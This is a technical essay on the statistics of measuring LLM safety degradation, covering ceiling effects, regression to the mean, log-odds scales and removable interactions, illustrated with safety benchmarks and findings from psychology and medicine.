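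Some jumps remain when the metric changes, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the squared error of the probabilities. All three scores improved abruptly once the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. A sudden collapse in a safety rate could likewise reflect either a steady or an abrupt decline in margins, and counting refusals can't distinguish between the two.

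### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers who have a model's weights can detect a weaker tendency to refuse before any response changes from refusal to compliance. They can give the model a prompt followed by the start of a standard refusal, such as "I can't", and measure the probability it assigns to those words.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured the log-probability of "I can't" for 658 prompts and rewritten versions of them. None of the rewritten prompts drew a detectable refusal, so a refusal count would score them all at zero. The average log-probability was −22.3 for the originals and −5.9 for the rewritten versions, a rise of 16.4. The phrase therefore typically became about 13 million times as likely, although its typical probability was still only 0.3%. Much of the rise has little to do with refusing, because 10.2 of the 16.4 units came from the word "I", which can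 begin many kinds of answer. The remaining 6.1 units mean that "can't" became about 450 times as likely to follow "I", a large change that a refusal count would miss.

The probability of a fixed phrase is an imperfect measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" in a small Llama model and checked it against 11,000 labelled responses. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. On a balanced sample, the measure had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refusal scored higher than a randomly chosen compliant response about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models can also refuse by redirecting the user or answering only part of a request.

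The log-probability of a refusal also has the weakness that it barely changes when models are very safe, because it can't rise above zero. When a margin falls from 6 to 4, the log-probability of the safe response falls only from −0.002 to −0.018. The log-odds fall by 2, because they also depend on the probability of the unsafe response, which grows sevenfold. Researchers therefore need the probabilities of both responses to study models that are close to 100% safe.

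Some commercial models also return token probabilities. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used them to study GPT-4.1 as a judge that scores texts from 0 to 5. On one creative-writing task, 100 greedy runs gave an average score of 5.00, the maximum. The scores alone did not show that the model also assigned a 7.4% probability to a score beginning with 4. When the prompt included a lower score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the average score fell to 4.36.

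### What a perfect score leaves open

A model that refuses all 100 prompts in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of no failures in 100 independent prompts would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score is thus compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After n prompts without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

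Two models with perfect scores can have very different margins. Suppose one model has a true failure rate of 0.01% (a margin of 9.2) and another has a rate of 1% (a margin of 4.6). On 100 prompts, the safer model is almost certain to get a perfect score, and the other has a 37% chance of getting one. If pressure then lowers both margins by 4, the safer model drops to 99.5% safe and the other to 64%. A tester who saw two perfect baselines would conclude that one model was far more brittle, although the pressure shifted both equally.

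The case for comparing models with matching baselines is weaker when both baselines are 100% safe. The two Llama 3 versions both started with an attack success rate of 0%, but after fine-tuning they were 1.4 apart in log-odds. If fine-tuning shifted the log-odds of both versions equally, baseline failure rates of 1% and 0.25% would produce that gap, and a short test could easily miss failures that rare. The version that ended up less safe may therefore have had equally durable safety training.

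A baseline estimated from a single failure is almost as uncertain as one estimated from none. GPT-5.5's 2% attack success rate corresponds to one success in 50 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 10.6%. If the attack success rate inside the harness was exactly 60%, the fall in log-odds could be anything from 2.5 to 8.0. The absolute drop is much less uncertain, between 49 and 60 percentage points. Log-odds remove the distortion from saturation, but they magnify the uncertainty in a baseline near 100% safe.

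Whether a model reaches the ceiling depends partly on the prompts. Larsen sorted prompts by topic and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable, but 89% of the 112 about copyright were. A benchmark of obviously harmful requests would put many models at the ceiling. More ambiguous requests could reveal differences between them, but would also test a somewhat different kind of safety.

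*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested several ways of generating text on 200 unsafe prompts. Ordinary generation refused 98.8% of them and three alternatives refused between 98.5% and 98.8%, with confidence intervals that reached 100%. These rates are too close to the ceiling to show which method is safest. The paper also scored two models, LLaDA and Dream, with two refusal detectors. A detector that looked for stock opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of LLaDA's responses and 69.5% of Dream's. A language model that judged the whole response found refusals in 97.5% and 91.5%, respectively. The same responses scored near the ceiling or far below it depending on the detector, and the two detectors ranked the models in opposite orders.

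A metric with more room to change may measure something other than safety. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, GPT-6-Luna had an attack success rate of 2.7% alone and 1.3% inside a drug-discovery harness, so it was close to 100% safe in both conditions. Its rate of explicit refusal fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. The harness changed how the model responded but did not make it give harmful answers more often.

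### Statistical tests near a limit

Ceilings also affect the statistical tests for whether one group changed more than another. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated scores from six kinds of distribution, moving all the groups towards a limit of the scale while keeping the true differences between them fixed. Some simulations had two factors with two levels each, the same design as a brittleness comparison.

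As the scores approached the limit, the tests detected fewer of the real differences and interactions. They were worst at detecting interactions that don't change the order of the groups. For example, a pressure might make both models less safe, one more than the other, without changing which is safer.

No method did best in every case. For most of the continuous distributions, tests that first converted scores to logarithms or log-odds did best. Rank-based tests did best on one of the two kinds of discrete score, a count of successes out of a fixed total, which is the kind of score a benchmark produces. On these scores, they detected real differences more often than a test on log-odds did, by up to 25 percentage points. But the simulated totals ranged only from 3 to 15, so this advantage may not hold for benchmarks with hundreds of prompts. Tests that discarded the most extreme scores usually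 did worst.

More seriously, as the ceiling or floor effect grew in the simulations, some methods' estimates of the difference wrongly shrank towards zero, and their confidence intervals narrowed. One Bayesian test, which weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none, came to favour no difference under every distribution. A finding that two models degraded equally near a ceiling is therefore weak evidence that they did, even with a narrow confidence interval. A statistical model that matched how the scores were generated performed best. It recovered the true difference, with intervals that widened as the scores approached the limit.

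### The attentional blink

A long-running question in psychology shows how a ceiling can create an interaction. People watching a rapid stream of items for two targets often miss the second if it follows soon after the first. Many theories of this effect, called the attentional blink, predict that a harder first target makes it larger. One measure of the blink is accuracy on the second target at the best time gap minus accuracy at the worst. In the equivalent comparison between language models, the short gap corresponds to the pressure and the easy first target to the safer model.

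Spalek, Lagroix and Di Lollo (2021), in *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, reviewed experiments that disagreed about whether the blink grows when the first target is harder. In one, it grew from 9 to 41 to 53 percentage points as difficulty increased. In every experiment where the blink grew with difficulty, the accuracy curves for easy and hard first targets met near 100% at long gaps between the targets. Where the curves stayed below the ceiling, they were roughly parallel. Spalek and colleagues conclude that the ceiling cut off the top of the easy curve, which made the blink for easy targets look smaller than it was.

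Two experiments that differed only in what the researchers measured provide evidence of a ceiling effect. Accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, showed a significant interaction between difficulty and time gap (p = 0.012). Reaction time, which has no upper limit, showed no significant interaction (p = 0.686). The reaction-time result doesn't prove that there was no interaction, and reaction times have a lower limit, but the ceiling on accuracy explains why the experiments disagreed. The same distortion in a safety test would make the safer model look more robust than it is.

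Some of the disagreement came from measuring the blink differently, as the area between the accuracy curve and 100%. In one experiment, this area was larger for the hard target (243 against 157), but the drop from best to worst accuracy was larger for the easy one (14 points against 9). Lower overall accuracy makes the area larger, even if the time gap makes no difference. Adding up a model's failures across several strengths of pressure would have the same flaw, because the total depends on both how unsafe the model already was and how much the pressure changed it.

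### The same problem at the floor

A model whose score starts near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, which studied whether models internally represent the difference between true and false statements. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. They then made the statements look unfamiliar, for example by adding typos or rearranging the words. They measured brittleness by how steeply the probe's score fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. The score is an AUC, the same statistic as the AUROC above, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

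Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes. It started at 0.59, against 0.94 to 0.98 for the three larger models. They reasoned that its decline would "necessarily be less negative, giving a false impression of robustness". It could fall only 0.09 before reaching chance, compared with at least 0.44 for the others.

The paper's results only partly support this. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions, the smallest model had a slope of −0.47, much shallower than the −1.30, −1.76 and −5.30 of the larger ones. But on simple true-or-false statements its slope was −0.71, steeper than the −0.45 and −0.43 of the next two sizes. A low starting score limits how far the score can fall, but the slope is that fall divided by the increase in surprise, so a small fall can still produce a steep slope if the text became only slightly more surprising. Leaving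 the model out was reasonable, but a low starting score doesn't guarantee that a weak model will look robust on every measure.

Room to fall also doesn't explain the result for the largest model. Its slope on the true-or-false statements was −1.53, more than three times as steep as the slopes of the two middle sizes, although all three started within 0.04 of one another. But when the team probed the models differently, by asking them directly whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly more robust.

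### Testing a ceiling explanation

A high baseline doesn't prove that a ceiling produced the result. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether a ceiling explained the result in their study of AI judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts many times, with and without a note that gave an earlier score below the pass mark. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A ceiling was a plausible explanation because many texts had started near the maximum of 5, where scores have more room to fall than to rise.

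Scores fell further when they started closer to the maximum of 5. The fall was 0.21 points larger for each point closer, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.41. When the team adjusted for the model and the type of task, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval widened to include zero. The team then looked only at the 60 combinations of model and text with baseline scores from 3.0 up to 4.5, which had room to move in both directions. Scores fell in 50 of the 60, by 0.23 points on average.

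The ceiling may have contributed to the falls that began near the top of the scale, but it can't explain those that began much lower. A safety study could run the same check by repeating its comparison on prompts that each model sometimes fails at baseline. If the supposedly brittle model still loses more safety on those prompts, the ceiling doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

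## How can chance make the safest models appear to fall furthest?

Under mild pressure, saturation makes a very safe model lose fewer percentage points than a less safe one, but chance tends to make it appear to lose more. A baseline score is partly luck, and the models with the highest scores have, on average, had the most good luck. That luck doesn't repeat when a tester measures them again, so their scores tend to fall even if the pressure has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

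Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1886, after finding that tall parents' children were on average shorter than their parents, and short parents' children were taller. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates it with data in which nothing changed. Two classmates each took the pulse of 185 students during the same practical class. Among students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 beats per minute, the second averaged 66.2, closer to the overall mean of about 73. The effect also appears in reverse, since among students whose second reading was between 55 and 65, the first averaged 65. A real rise in pulse between the readings would not produce both results.

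### Ten equally safe models

Suppose ten models all have a true safety rate of 90%, and a tester gives each one 100 prompts. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in each score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best model scores about 94.6% and the worst about 85.4%. (Counting whole prompts instead of using a bell curve puts the best at 94.3%.)

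The tester now repeats the test with no pressure. Every model's expected score is 90%, so the best-scoring model seems to lose 4.6 points and the worst-scoring model seems to gain 4.6. The best-scoring model's failure rate appears almost to double, from 5.4% to 10%. If the second test instead applies a pressure that lowers every model's expected score by exactly 10 points, the best-scoring model appears to lose 14.6 points and the worst-scoring model only 5.4. A tester could easily conclude that the safest model was nearly three times as brittle as the least safe one, although all ten models are identical.

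The example assumes that each model's luck is independent in the two tests. That is true if the prompts are new, or if every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe response each time. But if a model always fails on the same ten prompts and the tester reuses them, its score won't change. Real models fall between these cases. In Larsen's repeated runs, the label changed on some prompts but not on most. Fine-tuning adds another source of luck. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety results varied both between repeated generations from one model and between copies of a model fine-tuned with different random seeds. It asks reviewers to weigh the value of running five models once each against running one model five times.

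### Why loss follows the baseline

A natural way to check whether safer models are more brittle is to plot each model's change in safety against its baseline. Chance error tilts this plot. Write the measured baseline as s₀ = t₀ + e₀, where t₀ is the true rate and e₀ is the error, and the measured rate under pressure as s₁ = t₁ + e₁. Then

change = s₁ − s₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + e₁ − e₀.

The random error in a model's baseline measurement, e₀, is added to its baseline score and subtracted from its change in score. If chance raises the baseline score, the model's point on the plot is too far right and too low, and an error in the other direction puts it too far left and too high. The points therefore slope downwards even if the models' true baselines and true losses are unrelated.

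The size of the tilt depends on the reliability of the baseline scores, which is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences:

reliability = Var(t₀) / [Var(t₀) + Var(e₀)].

If the pressure lowers every model's true rate by the same amount, the only thing linking change to baseline is e₀. The covariance between them is −Var(e₀), and dividing by the variance of the measured baselines gives

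expected slope = −Var(e₀) / [Var(t₀) + Var(e₀)] = −(1 − reliability).

The ten identical models have a reliability of 0 and an expected slope of −1, so each extra point of baseline predicts one more point of loss. If the true rates instead had a standard deviation of 4 points around 90%, a test of 100 prompts would have a reliability of about 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64, and the expected slope would be −0.36. With 1,000 prompts, the expected slope would be −0.05.

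Medical researchers have repeatedly encountered this problem. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that the drugs worked best in patients with very high pressure. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that this relationship disappeared when researchers used a more suitable analysis.

Even without measurement error, a change is correlated with the baseline used to calculate it. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, credit the statistician P. D. Oldham with showing this in 1962. If two sets of measurements are unrelated but have equal variance, the correlation between the first set and the drop from first to second is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the two sets have a correlation of r, this correlation becomes √[(1 − r)/2],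 which is still 0.22 at r = 0.9. Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for testing the correlation between baseline and drop.

Switching to relative loss doesn't help. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, reanalysed a study of 47 surgically treated gum defects. Deeper pockets appeared to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.354 (p = 0.015). But Tu calculated that the correlation would be 0.63 if depth made no difference to the percentage. The observed correlation was significantly lower, so the deeper pockets had shrunk by a smaller percentage. Log-odds can make the problem worse because they magnify the error in a baseline near 100%.

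### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to run the baseline twice. Bland advises researchers to use one measurement to select cases and another to analyse them. In the ten-model example, the tester would pick out the top scorer with the first run, measure its baseline again, and find about 90%. Repeating a test is far easier with a language model than with a patient. But the errors in the two runs must be independent, and a judge that consistently scores one model too high will inflate both of its baselines. Plotting the change against the baseline that was not used to calculate it removes the false slope, but Chiolero and colleagues note that error in that baseline also weakens any true slope. With a reliability of 0.64, a true slope of −0.5 would appear as −0.32.

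Oldham proposed plotting the change against the average of the two scores instead. If the errors e₀ and e₁ are independent and equally variable, e₁ − e₀ is uncorrelated with e₀ + e₁, so the false slope disappears. The CBU statistics Wiki's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* demonstrates this with ten pairs of random numbers. The drop had a correlation of 0.60 with the first number, but only 0.16 with the sum of the two. The page also explains the statisticians Tu and Gilthorpe's argument that Oldham's method amounts to comparing two variances, to test whether scores are more spread out after the change than before it.

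However, scores also spread out when individuals change by different amounts, whatever their baselines, as Chiolero and colleagues point out. The method also relates change to the midpoint of the two scores rather than to the baseline, which is a slightly different question. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), who study recovery from stroke, add in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* that the method doesn't deal with ceilings. If patients bunch together near the top of a scale, their scores become less spread out even if all of them improved equally.

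Safety rates have the reverse problem, because pressure usually moves them away from the ceiling. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points at a safety rate of 95% and 4.6 points at 70%. Errors under pressure therefore vary more than errors at baseline, so the two no longer cancel out, and Oldham's method will tend to make safer models look more robust than they are.

Oldham's method fails badly when a study includes only cases with high baselines. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, simulated weight-loss programmes that admitted only men with a body mass index of at least 30. When initial weight made no difference to the effect, the method produced a false relationship every time. When heavier men did lose more, with a correlation of −0.39 in the whole population, the method gave +0.13 in the selected group. Comparing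 the result with an untreated control group reduced the false positives to about 5% to 7%, but the size of the relationship was still wrong. A study that admits only models scoring above 90% selects in the same way, and its control group would be the same models tested again without pressure.

The statistician Nils Blomqvist's method corrects the slope directly:

corrected slope = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k), where k = 1 − reliability.

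With a reliability of 0.64, the correction changes a measured slope of −0.36 to 0 and a slope of −0.50 to −0.22. In simulations of children's growth by Chiolero and colleagues, the method recovered the true relationship on average when they knew the size of the measurement error. If a tester wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.8 when the true figure was 0.64, the slope of −0.36 would become −0.20, suggesting a relationship that doesn't exist. When both tests use the same prompts, the usual formula for the standard error is a poor guide to reliability because it includes luck in the choice of prompts, which carries over from one test to the next. Repeated baseline runs give a better estimate. A slope fitted to eight or ten models is very uncertain, and no correction can do much about that.

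Shrinkage corrects the individual scores. It moves each baseline towards the group average by an amount that depends on the reliability:

estimated true rate = average + reliability × (score − average).

With a reliability of 0.64 and an average of 90%, a score of 94.6% is adjusted toward the average, to 92.9%. The tester then measures the loss from 92.9%. This works well if the models are broadly alike. If a model really is exceptional, the adjustment lowers its score too far and makes its estimate depend on which other models the study includes.

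### The same effect on individual prompts

Chance also affects measures that follow each prompt separately. If a model has a 90% chance of responding safely to every prompt, it will answer about 90 of 100 prompts safely and 10 unsafely. When the tester runs the same test again, about 9 of the 90 prompts first answered safely get an unsafe response, and about 9 of the other 10 get a safe one. The safety rate stays at 90%, but a measure that counts only prompts answered safely at baseline records a loss of 10% and no gains.

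With this measure, chance makes less safe models appear to degrade more. Even if compression had no effect, a model with a 70% chance of responding safely to each prompt would appear to lose 30% of its safe responses, and a model with a 98% chance only 2%. The flip count in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* is a measure of this kind. Counting flips between two runs without compression would show how many to expect by chance.

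A model that passes a prompt once may therefore still fail it on another try. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared a brief test in the style of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH with one that sampled each prompt many more times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was smaller in the longer test. Some models with similar results in the brief test also differed more in how often they failed in the longer one.

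### Reliable change between model versions

Two studies from 2026 followed changes question by question. Both tested accuracy rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology to 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Therapists use the index to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the error in the test. It divides the change by the standard error of the difference between two scores, and a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable. Four small models answered each question ten times, and Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. In both families, a change was reliable if the newer model gave at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten than the older one.

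Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but these small increases combined gains on many questions with losses on many others. Cacioli set aside the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 952 that remained for Llama, 34% reliably improved and 28% reliably deteriorated. Of the 652 for Qwen, 47% reliably improved and 39% reliably deteriorated. Among the questions on which Llama 3's accuracy had been 20% or lower, 163 improved and none deteriorated, while among those on which it had been at least 80%, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli describes this as regression toward the middle.

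Sampling luck can explain little of the pattern. Llama 3's reliability was 0.97 across the full set, so error in the baseline should produce a slope of only about −0.03. Limited room for scores to change matters more, since a question that Llama 3 answered correctly at most once in ten tries can't lose two correct answers. The exclusion rule strengthens the pattern, because a question that Llama 3 always got right stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it wrong at least once. Llama 3 had a perfect or zero score on 1,430 questions, and the rule removed 1,048 of them. The other 382, or 40% of the questions analysed, were included only because their scores had changed, and each score could change in only one direction.

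Regression to the mean doesn't obviously explain the differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on balance in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics, psychology and economics but got worse in law. Cacioli argues that regression would affect the same subjects in both families, so the developers' training of each version must have caused the reversals. This assumes that the same subjects were initially hard for both families. The evidence for real deterioration is also weaker for Qwen. Its 254 deteriorated questions were within the range Cacioli obtained by shuffling the version labels, which had an upper limit of 299, while Llama's 270 exceeded the corresponding limit of 229.

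Cacioli also checked how well a single greedy answer per question would have detected Llama's reliable changes. This method missed 42% of them, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

### When questions are reworded

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge. A language model reworded each problem in about 20 ways on average, such as making it more polite or turning it into a story, and another checked that the correct answer had not changed. The team counted a problem as lost if a model solved the original but failed at least one rewording, and as gained if it failed the original but solved at least one rewording.

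Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, losses minus gains rose almost linearly with baseline accuracy (r = 0.98, slope 1.08). Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording. If the same were true of safety, the safest models would be the most brittle.

But a model can lose only problems it solved and gain only problems it failed. Let p be the baseline accuracy, a the share of solved problems that are lost, and g the share of failed problems that are gained. Then

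losses − gains = ap − g(1 − p) = (a + g)p − g.

If a and g are the same for every model, this is an exact straight line. Differences in how far each model can fall would alone produce a correlation of 1.00, even if every model were equally sensitive to wording, so the observed 0.98 is not evidence that stronger models are more sensitive.

The values of a and g, calculated for each pair from the published figures, average 0.81 and 0.76. If they were constant, the slope would be 1.57. The observed slope is shallower because stronger models lost a smaller share of the problems they had solved. Mistral-7B solved 9% of the harder mathematics problems at baseline and lost all of those, while GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of the school arithmetic problems and lost 60% of those. Across the 24 pairs, the correlation between baseline accuracy and the share lost is −0.88, so by this measure the stronger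 models look less brittle.

That result is also partly arithmetic, because the team gave the models many chances to fail. A model with a 90% chance of solving any wording of any problem would fail at least one of 20 rewordings 88% of the time. Out of 100 problems, it would lose 79 (solving the original but failing at least one rewording) and gain 10 (failing the original but solving at least one rewording), although its average accuracy on the rewordings would still be 90%. A model with a 50% chance would lose practically every problem it had solved. Thakur and colleagues had the models answer at temperature 0, but that doesn't remove the luck of which wording came first.

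Looking at one rewording at a time avoids this problem and shows that rewording did real damage. Rewriting problems in the style of a computer program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. At the average baseline accuracy of 59%, that is about 24 problems lost and 9 gained in every 100. Those figures pool all eight models, so we can't tell from them whether the stronger models got worse by more. Comparing each model's average accuracy across the rewordings with its accuracy on the originals would be a fairer test.

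## Which differences in degradation survive any change of scale?

Repeated runs and larger tests reduce random error, but they don't show whether to measure a loss in percentage points, in log-odds or on some other scale. Some comparisons give the same result on every scale that preserves the order of safety rates. Psychologists who study memory worked out how to recognise these comparisons.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, noted that psychologists count how many words people recall to learn about the information stored in memory, which they can't observe. Recall presumably rises with the amount of information, but the shape of the curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Equal drops in recall may therefore reflect unequal losses of information. The same problem arises when a tester uses safety rates to judge how far a pressure has weakened a model's tendency to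 behave safely.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h.

### The crossing test

Suppose model A is safer than model B at baseline and a pressure makes both less safe. A change of scale replaces each safety rate with a new score. The only rule is that a higher rate must get a higher score. In the invented example used earlier, A falls from 98% to 90% and B from 70% to 55%. The table shows three sets of scores that satisfy the rule.

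| | 55% | 70% | 90% | 98% | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Scale 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The models are equally brittle on the first scale, A is more brittle on the second, and B is more brittle on the third. A difference is called removable if it disappears on some order-preserving scale. Loftus made the same point with four recall rates and four possible curves linking recall to memory. Two of the curves preserved the original difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

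Now suppose that A falls to 50%, while B still falls from 70% to 55%. A's fall covers the whole range of B's fall and more, so any scale that keeps the rates in the same order gives A the larger loss. On a graph with one line for each model, the lines cross, because A starts above B and ends below it.

Without a crossing, some scale always makes the two losses equal. If the two falls don't overlap, as in the table, a new scale can stretch one without affecting the other. If they do overlap, as when A falls from 90% to 60% and B from 70% to 50%, the shared range between 70% and 60% adds the same amount to both losses. The rest of A's fall is from 90% to 70%, and the rest of B's is from 60% to 50%. Those ranges don't overlap, so a scale can make them equal.

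All four measures of brittleness rank models by how far the safety rate s falls on some order-preserving scale. The absolute drop uses s itself, and the fall in log-odds uses the log-odds of s. Relative loss ranks models in the same order as the fall in ln s, and the failure ratio ranks them in the same order as the fall in −ln(1 − s). If one model starts safer than another and ends less safe, all four measures therefore rank it as more brittle. A count of flipped prompts can disagree, because it depends on more than the safety rates.

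A difference also survives any order-preserving change of scale if one model becomes safer and the other less safe, because such a change cannot turn a gain into a loss. In the chemistry harness described earlier, GPT-5.5 became less safe and GPT-5.2 became safer, and their safety ranking also reversed.

If two models start at exactly the same rate, the one that ends lower has lost more on every scale. Loftus counts this as a crossing, but Wagenmakers and colleagues put it in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable", because a test can rarely establish that two rates are exactly equal. This is especially hard near a ceiling or floor, where tests have little power to detect small differences. The two Llama 3 versions that began with an attack success rate of 0% are a borderline case.

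### Do people who learn more forget more slowly?

Psychologists studying forgetting argued over this issue for years. In 1983 Slamecka and McElree reported that how fast people forgot verbal material didn't depend on how well they had first learned it. They measured forgetting by the drop in the number of items recalled, which was about the same after strong and weak initial learning.

A change of scale can make equal drops unequal. Wagenmakers and colleagues show this with a hypothetical experiment in which recall falls equally after high and low initial learning. If an S-shaped curve links recall to stored information, the high-learning group has lost more information. A finding that two language models lost the same number of percentage points therefore depends on the scale as much as a finding that one lost more.

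Wagenmakers and colleagues also note that after a long enough delay, recall approaches zero however much people learned, so those who started higher must eventually lose more items. This larger loss doesn't show that they forget at a faster rate. Similarly, a large absolute drop in a very safe model under severe pressure doesn't show that its safety degrades at a faster rate.

Slamecka argued that researchers could study forgetting without a theory of the processes behind it. Another psychologist, Bogartz, replied that the word "forgetting" already refers to a psychological process, so anyone who uses it has adopted a theory, however informal. Likewise, anyone who calls a model "brittle" and means more than a fall in a particular score has adopted a theory.

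Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, proposed comparing the curves horizontally, by measuring how long recall takes to fall from one level to a lower one rather than how far it falls in a given time. If recall takes longer to fall between the same two levels in people who learned more, they forget more slowly.

In a hypothetical example, people who studied a list thoroughly recall 80%, 60%, 50% and 45% of it on four successive days, and people who studied it briefly recall 60%, 40%, 30% and 25%. Both groups lose 35 points, so a vertical comparison shows no difference. But a horizontal comparison shows that the thorough group forgets more slowly, because it takes two days to fall from 60% to 45%, while the other group takes about three-quarters of a day.

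Changing the recall scale doesn't affect this result as long as the order of scores is preserved, because relabelling 60% and 45% doesn't change when each group reaches them. The method depends on the units of time instead. The psychologist John Wixted, who called the two criteria vertical and horizontal parallelism, warned in 1990 that without an agreed approach it would be hard to analyse what affects the course of forgetting.

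Researchers still use vertical comparisons. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (2022) compared people who had studied material two, four or six times, after delays of 30 seconds, a day and a week. Three of the nine comparisons between groups and delays showed a substantial difference. According to the paper, a floor effect might have hidden faster forgetting in the two-repetition group, where 9 of 20 people scored zero after a week.

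Many psychologists apparently didn't know that scale could matter in this way. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, graphs from invented experiments and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about an underlying process. One graph compared how much younger and older adults recalled after short and long delays, and showed an interaction that a change of scale could remove. Only four people recognized this. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned the problem. In a year's issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only 4 of the 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each were clearly or apparently nonremovable.

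### Crossings among the OASIS agents

The OASIS refusal rates contain some crossings. The table gives one pair from the run sampled at temperature 0.6 and one from the run with greedy decoding. As before, the baseline is the condition in which the simulation supplied the right tool.

| Model | Decoding | Tool supplied | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random | 87.5% | 43.7% |
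| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 72.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Greedy | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | Greedy | 91.5% | 77.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro starts 15.5 points above Flash and ends 13.3 points below it, so Pro lost more on any order-preserving scale. With 375 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for these gaps are roughly 10 to 21 points and 6 to 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The four measures all show a larger loss for Pro, with an absolute drop of 44 points against Flash's 15, a relative loss of 50% against 21%, a failure ratio of 4.5 against 1.5, and a fall in log-odds of 2.2 against 0.7.

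Because the models cross, the scale instead affects which one is safer on average. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) proves that in comparisons of this shape, the smallest of three effects always depends on the scale. The three effects are the average gap between the models, the average effect of the pressure, and the difference in how the pressure affects each model. Here the smallest is the gap between the models, since Pro's two refusal rates average 65.6% and Flash's average 64.5%. If the tester averages logarithms instead, which gives a geometric mean, Flash comes out ahead by 64.1% to 61.8%.

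The evidence from the greedy run is weaker because Pro's baseline was only 78.1% against Flash's 73.1%, a gap that chance could explain, though Pro again ended far lower. Ma and colleagues describe the results as nearly the same under both kinds of decoding, but Pro's baseline was one of the exceptions.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 also cross in the greedy run, but the lines are too close for a firm conclusion. GPT-5-mini starts 3.7 points higher and ends 1.9 points lower, and that final gap is only seven tasks out of 375. Its confidence interval runs from about 8 points in GPT-5's favour to 4 points in GPT-5-mini's. A test would need around 3,900 tasks for a 1.9-point gap to be statistically significant. The random run gives the same ordering, with a final gap of five tasks, but it reuses the same tasks, so it adds little independent evidence.

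A crossing, where one model is safer in the first condition and the other is safer in the second, is convincing only if the gap between the models is convincing in each condition. If two models had equal true safety rates in each condition, their measured lines would still cross about half the time by chance.

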